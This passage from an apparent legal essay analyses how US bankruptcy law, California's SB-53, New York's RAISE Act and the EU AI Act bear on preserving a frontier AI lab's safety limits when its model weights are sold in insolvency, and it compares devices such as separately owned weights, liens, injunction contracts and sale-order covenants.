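A trustee cannot reject a statute, and a buyer must obey the laws that govern its own conduct. In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the Supreme Court wrote that anyone in possession of a toxic site, including a buyer from a bankruptcy trustee, must comply with the state's environmental laws. The only statutory duties a sale order can cut off are those the buyer would inherit from the seller, such as the retired miners' health premiums.

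The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires each large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

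New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in the state, and must renew it whenever ownership of the model changes. The statement lists names, addresses, major owners and contacts. New York would learn who had bought the model, but the buyer would not need the state's approval. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's financial regulator has broad power to make rules under the act, so it might ask buyers for more.

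Both statutes may not cover a buyer at all. They define a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that buys finished weights and only runs them has not trained a model. If it fine-tunes the model, a regulator could argue that the original training run counts toward the threshold, because under both statutes the total for a modified model includes that run. The buyer could answer that the definition counts only the computing power "the person has used".

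The revenue test creates another gap. A developer counts as large only if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. If a newly formed company that no large firm controls bought a lab's models in March 2027, it would have no 2026 revenue, so it would not have to publish a framework before 2028. These are inferences from the wording of the statutes, and no court appears to have considered them.

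Neither statute requires a pause. If a lab promises in its framework to stop training at a certain level of danger, the state can enforce that promise because the lab must comply with its framework. But the lab can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and a buyer would write its own. The New York bill that passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026 amendments dropped that rule. The state laws also face federal opposition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a presidential order for agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard".

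The EU AI Act comes closer to a pause. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market. A buyer that sold the model there under its own name would probably count as a provider, although the Act's definition refers to a company that develops a model or has one developed. The buyer could avoid the rules by leaving the EU market, and the Commission can restrict a model's availability but not its training.

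Foreign buyers face separate controls. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can review a foreign company's purchase of an American business, even out of bankruptcy, and the president can block it. In 2012 the Chinese company Wanxiang won the auction for A123 Systems, a bankrupt battery maker. An American company bought A123's government business separately, and the committee cleared Wanxiang's purchase. Export controls can also keep technology from particular countries and users, but in May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would not enforce a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. None of these controls would stop an American buyer from dropping a safety limit.

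### Safety law while the case is open

The estate has to obey safety laws too. Section 959(b) requires a trustee or debtor in possession to operate property according to state law. This requirement fits a safety statute better than it fits directors' duties, because a safety statute protects outsiders. A bankrupt lab would have to keep following its safety framework, including the part on securing unreleased weights, even after cutting staff. But if other courts follow the 23andMe ruling, section 959(b) will not govern the sale itself.

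A regulator can act before the bankruptcy case ends. Section 362(b)(4) of the Bankruptcy Code exempts governments from the automatic stay when they enforce their police or regulatory powers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Bankruptcy And The Government As Regulator* describes two tests for this exemption. In one, courts ask whether the government is protecting the public or its own financial interests, and in the other, whether it is carrying out public policy or settling private rights. A suit to make a lab secure its model weights should pass both. A state could also sue over past violations, but it would have to collect any penalty through the bankruptcy case.

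The Justice Department advised, in guidance now archived, that a government needs relief from the stay before it takes control of estate property. Congress amended the exception to the stay in 1998, and it now also covers some acts of control, so a state has a good argument that it could enforce a ban on releasing weights without first asking the bankruptcy judge. The judge could still halt the state's action under the court's general powers, as some judges did in older cases. The exception also helps only if the lab is breaking a law, and neither state's statute forbids a sale to a careless buyer.

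An estate might also run out of money to guard a model that nobody wants to buy. The closest precedent is *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986). Quanta Resources, a waste oil processor, went bankrupt with about 470,000 gallons of oil containing highly toxic PCBs. The Bankruptcy Code lets a trustee abandon property that is burdensome or worth little to the estate. Quanta's trustee abandoned its New York site, removed the 24-hour guards and shut down the fire-suppression system. New York then spent about $2.5 million decontaminating the site.

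The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. If a trustee wanted to stop paying for secure storage of an old model that could still help someone build a weapon, a state could cite the ruling and ask the judge to order the estate to secure or delete the weights before the trustee abandons them.

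The trustee would reply that the Court in *Midlantic* limited the exception to "imminent and identifiable harm" and that the theft and misuse of a model are speculative. The four dissenters would have allowed an exception only for a genuine emergency, such as dynamite on a furnace in a schoolhouse basement. No court appears to have applied *Midlantic* to model weights. An estate would also sell a valuable frontier model rather than abandon it, and the ruling does not require a judge to reject a dangerous buyer.

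### Why a promise needs something behind it

Private parties can write stricter limits than these statutes contain, including a duty to pause. But a promise alone may be worth little in bankruptcy. Sanofi sold Mallinckrodt the rights to a drug for $100,000 and a perpetual royalty of 1% of annual net sales above $10 million. Mallinckrodt later filed for bankruptcy, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit (2024) held that the right to future royalties was an unsecured claim that the bankruptcy could discharge. Hunton's *Recent Third Circuit Mallinckrodt Opinion Highlights the Bankruptcy Benefits* quotes the court's suggestions for how Sanofi could have protected itself, which included licensing the drug or keeping a security interest in it.

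A lab's supporters could try both methods with model weights. The table compares them with two other methods. Its answers are predictions from general bankruptcy law, because no court appears to have tested any of the four on a frontier model.

| Device | Could the estate reject it? | Could it sell free of it? | Could it undo it? | Cost to lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate owner licenses the weights to the lab | Yes, but it would lose the model | Probably not | Yes, if the lab gave the weights away too cheaply | High; no lien on the weights |
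| Lien securing the safety duty | It could reject the duty, but the lien would remain | Often, by paying the lienholder | Yes, if the lab received too little for it | High if it ranks ahead of them |
| Contract with a right to an injunction | Yes | Probably | It would rarely need to | Low |
| Covenant in the sale order | No | Not in the same case | Only through an appeal or a change to the order | A lower sale price |

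### Weights that a separate entity owns

A lab could have another entity, the holder, own the weights and license them to the lab. The licence would set the safety limits and ban any transfer without the holder's consent. If the lab went bankrupt, its estate would have only the licence. According to legislative notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 11* (2020), an interest that is limited in the debtor's hands is "equally limited in the hands of the estate".

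If a court treated the licence like a nonexclusive patent licence, the holder could refuse to deal with a buyer that rejected the limits. Even if the estate could assign the licence without the holder's consent, the buyer would have to accept all its terms, including the limits.

The entity that holds the weights should have almost no debts, to protect it from bankruptcy. A charity would suit this role, because creditors cannot force a nonprofit into bankruptcy and the charity rules would cover a sale of its property. The holder should also pay a fair price for the weights, or own each model from the start and pay the lab to train it. If the holder and the lab do not act as separate entities, a judge can merge their assets, though the Third Circuit reserves this remedy for extreme cases.

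This arrangement is weakest for new models, which labs train constantly, because the holder would own each one only if the contract gave it ownership. The estate could reject that contract and would probably own any model it trained from scratch after the filing. It might also train a replacement on the licensed model's answers, so the licence should forbid that.

Lenders would lose their claim on the lab's models, its most valuable collateral, although they could still take liens on its chips and cash. Stockholders would probably pay less for a company that did not own its models. The change would be especially hard for an established lab, because its investors and lenders provided their money on the understanding that it owned its models.

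### A lien that secures the safety duty

Under Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a lien can secure a debt or a promise to do something. A lab could promise a safety nonprofit that it would pause training under set conditions, agree on damages for a breach and give the nonprofit a lien on the weights. If the estate rejected the promise, the nonprofit would have a secured claim instead of an unsecured one.

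The estate could still sell the weights free of the lien if it met one of the conditions in section 363(f). The lien would then usually move to the sale proceeds, so the nonprofit would get money and the buyer would get a model without limits. But the nonprofit could use its right to the money to bargain.

Suppose a lab owes a senior lender $4 billion, and the nonprofit has a second-ranking lien for $5 billion in agreed damages. If a careless bidder bought the lab for $6 billion, the nonprofit would take the $2 billion left after the senior lender was paid, leaving aside case costs, and the unsecured creditors would get nothing. If a careful bidder offered $5 billion, the nonprofit could give up its share in exchange for a sale to that bidder. The unsecured creditors would then get $1 billion, which gives them a reason to support the safer sale.

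This strategy depends on a judge accepting the $5 billion figure. Courts refuse to enforce agreed damages that amount to a penalty, and a nonprofit would struggle to show that it had lost billions. If the lab had not yet broken its promise when the estate sold the weights, the judge might value the claim at very little. The nonprofit would also have to give something of real value, such as a loan, in exchange for the lien, or the estate might be able to cancel the lien. Lenders would probably insist on being paid before the nonprofit, which would leave it with nothing in a low-priced sale.

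### A contract with an outside party

A lab could make the same promise without a lien and agree that the outside party can get an injunction. This would cost lenders little and, unlike a purpose clause, would give the outside party a right to enforce the limit while the lab was solvent.

In bankruptcy, the estate could reject the contract, and the outside party would then want to keep its right to an injunction instead of settling for a share of the money. Under the Bankruptcy Code, a right to an injunction counts as an ordinary claim if the breach also gives rise to a right to payment. Courts disagree on how to apply this rule. In *In re Udell* (1994), the Seventh Circuit let a carpet company pursue an injunction against a former employee under a non-compete agreement, even though the agreement also provided for damages. In 1997, the Third Circuit held that money could satisfy the claims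 of pilots who wanted places on Continental Airlines' seniority list.

The bigger problem is that the buyer never signed the contract. Even if the injunction survived, it would bind the old company, which would no longer have the models. The contract could require the lab to get the same promise from anyone who acquired the weights. If the estate ignored that clause, the outside party would have an unsecured claim for a loss it could hardly measure. Its best chance would be to object before the sale closed.

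### Covenants in the sale order

A covenant in the sale order avoids this problem because the buyer accepts the limit itself, as TTAM did with its privacy terms for 23andMe's data. The covenant should set a specific limit, such as a ban on starting a larger training run until an outside evaluator has tested the previous model. It should also name who can enforce it and require any later buyer to accept the same terms. A buyer that broke the covenant could face contempt of court.

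Another court might later have to interpret the sale order. After the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy sale had not removed the golf course restriction, the buyer asked the bankruptcy court to reopen the case and declare the ruling void. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Mid-City Bank v. Skyline Woods Homeowners Association* reports that in 2011 the Eighth Circuit upheld the refusal to reopen the case, because the state court also had power to interpret the sale order and its decision was binding. A state court could therefore enforce a safety covenant years later, or interpret it more narrowly than the bankruptcy judge had intended.

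A lab cannot secure this kind of covenant in advance, because the covenant needs a willing buyer and a judge who accepts any loss in price. The lab could improve its chances by asking lenders to agree, when they make a loan, to support a sale to a careful buyer up to a stated discount. If the buyer later went bankrupt, its trustee could try to sell the models free of the covenant.

### Clauses that delete or hand over the weights

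If a lab agreed to delete its models or hand them to a trust on becoming insolvent, to keep them from any buyer, section 541(c)(1)(B) of the Bankruptcy Code would still bring the weights into the estate. Under a similar rule in section 365(e)(1), as Cooley's *Are “Termination On Bankruptcy” Contract Clauses Enforceable?* explains, nobody may end or change an executory contract after a bankruptcy filing solely because of a term triggered by insolvency or bankruptcy.

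According to JD Supra's *The Devil's Dictionary of Bankruptcy*, the Code does not cancel every such clause for every purpose. For example, section 365(e)(2) can allow a licensor to enforce a bankruptcy termination clause if the law would excuse the licensor from dealing with anyone but the original licensee. A separate owner of the weights could try to use this exception, although it might need the judge's permission to act during the stay.

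A lab could also license its weights from a separate owner, under a clause that ends the licence if an outside inspector finds that the lab no longer protects them properly. Because that trigger is unrelated to money, sections 365(e)(1) and 541(c)(1)(B) would probably not override the clause. If the lab owned the weights itself, the clause would be only another promise that the estate could break.

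If the lab handed over the weights before filing, the trustee would try to undo the transfer under section 548, which covers transfers made in the two years before bankruptcy. The trustee can undo a transfer if the lab intended to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. The trustee can also undo a transfer made in good faith if the lab received less than reasonably equivalent value and was insolvent, became insolvent as a result, had too little capital left, or was taking on debts it could not expect to pay. State law often lets the trustee look back four years.

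Suppose an insolvent lab gives a trust weights worth $5 billion for $1, eight months before it files. The trustee could recover the weights or their value without proving bad intent. If the trust had paid $5 billion, the trustee would have to prove bad intent, and could argue that the clause existed to keep the weights from creditors. The lab would answer that it existed to keep a dangerous model from careless owners. A clause adopted years earlier, while the lab was healthy, would support the lab's answer but might not protect the transfer, because a court would probably test the lab's finances as of the date the weights changed hands.

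Deleting the weights is harder to reverse than transferring them because no one receives them. The creditors' main recourse would be to have the estate sue the directors. Directors of a public benefit corporation might invoke the safe harbor that protected MPower's board, but they would have to show that a person of sound judgment could approve destroying the company's main asset. Once the company files for bankruptcy, the weights belong to the estate, and anyone who deleted them without the court's approval would risk sanctions.

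Supporters of a safety limit could instead pay the estate to delete the model, as a Disney subsidiary did with Toysmart's customer list. But a frontier lab's creditors would expect close to the highest bid for its models. Deleting the model would also prevent any good it could do, and would not stop a competitor from building a similar one.

### Changing the law

Congress could extend the charity rules to PBCs, so that a bankrupt PBC could transfer its property only as state law allows outside bankruptcy. On its own, this would probably achieve little. The charity rules are useful because many states supervise sales by nonprofits, whereas Delaware leaves a PBC's sale to its board and stockholders. The change might preserve the directors' balancing duty and a stockholder vote, but it would not give the public a right to object. Delaware would have to create that right, perhaps by letting its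 attorney general review sales of powerful models.

A more modest amendment would create a role like that of the consumer privacy ombudsman. An independent expert could advise the judge on whether a bidder could secure the model weights and whether it would accept the seller's safety limits. The judge would then at least have evidence about the danger before approving a sale.

The simplest fix is to amend state safety law. California and New York could apply their statutes to anyone who owns or operates a frontier model, not just to those who trained it. They could also require a buyer to keep the seller's safety framework until the state had reviewed a replacement. Because this rule would apply to solvent and bankrupt companies alike, a trustee would struggle to argue that it interfered with bankruptcy. The rule would impose a pause only if the framework or the statute contained one.

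Lenders would object that such laws raise the cost of borrowing. Suppose a lab borrows $10 billion against its weights and has a 5% chance of defaulting each year. If the lender expects to recover 80% of the loan after a default, its expected loss is 1% a year. If a safety rule deters bidders and cuts recovery to 60%, the expected loss doubles to 2%. The lender would need about $100 million more in interest each year to cover the difference.

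The objection is correct but incomplete, because a higher interest rate may just reflect the cost of a promise that the lab chose to make. Lenders who know about a safety limit in advance can charge for it, while the public currently bears the risk that a sale will remove the limit. Nonprofit hospitals still borrow even though state regulators can restrict their sale, which suggests that labs could still borrow too, though perhaps not cheaply.

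A rule that applied only to PBCs could also backfire, because a lab facing higher interest rates might give up its PBC status to borrow more cheaply. Applying the rule to every owner of a dangerous model would not give labs that incentive.
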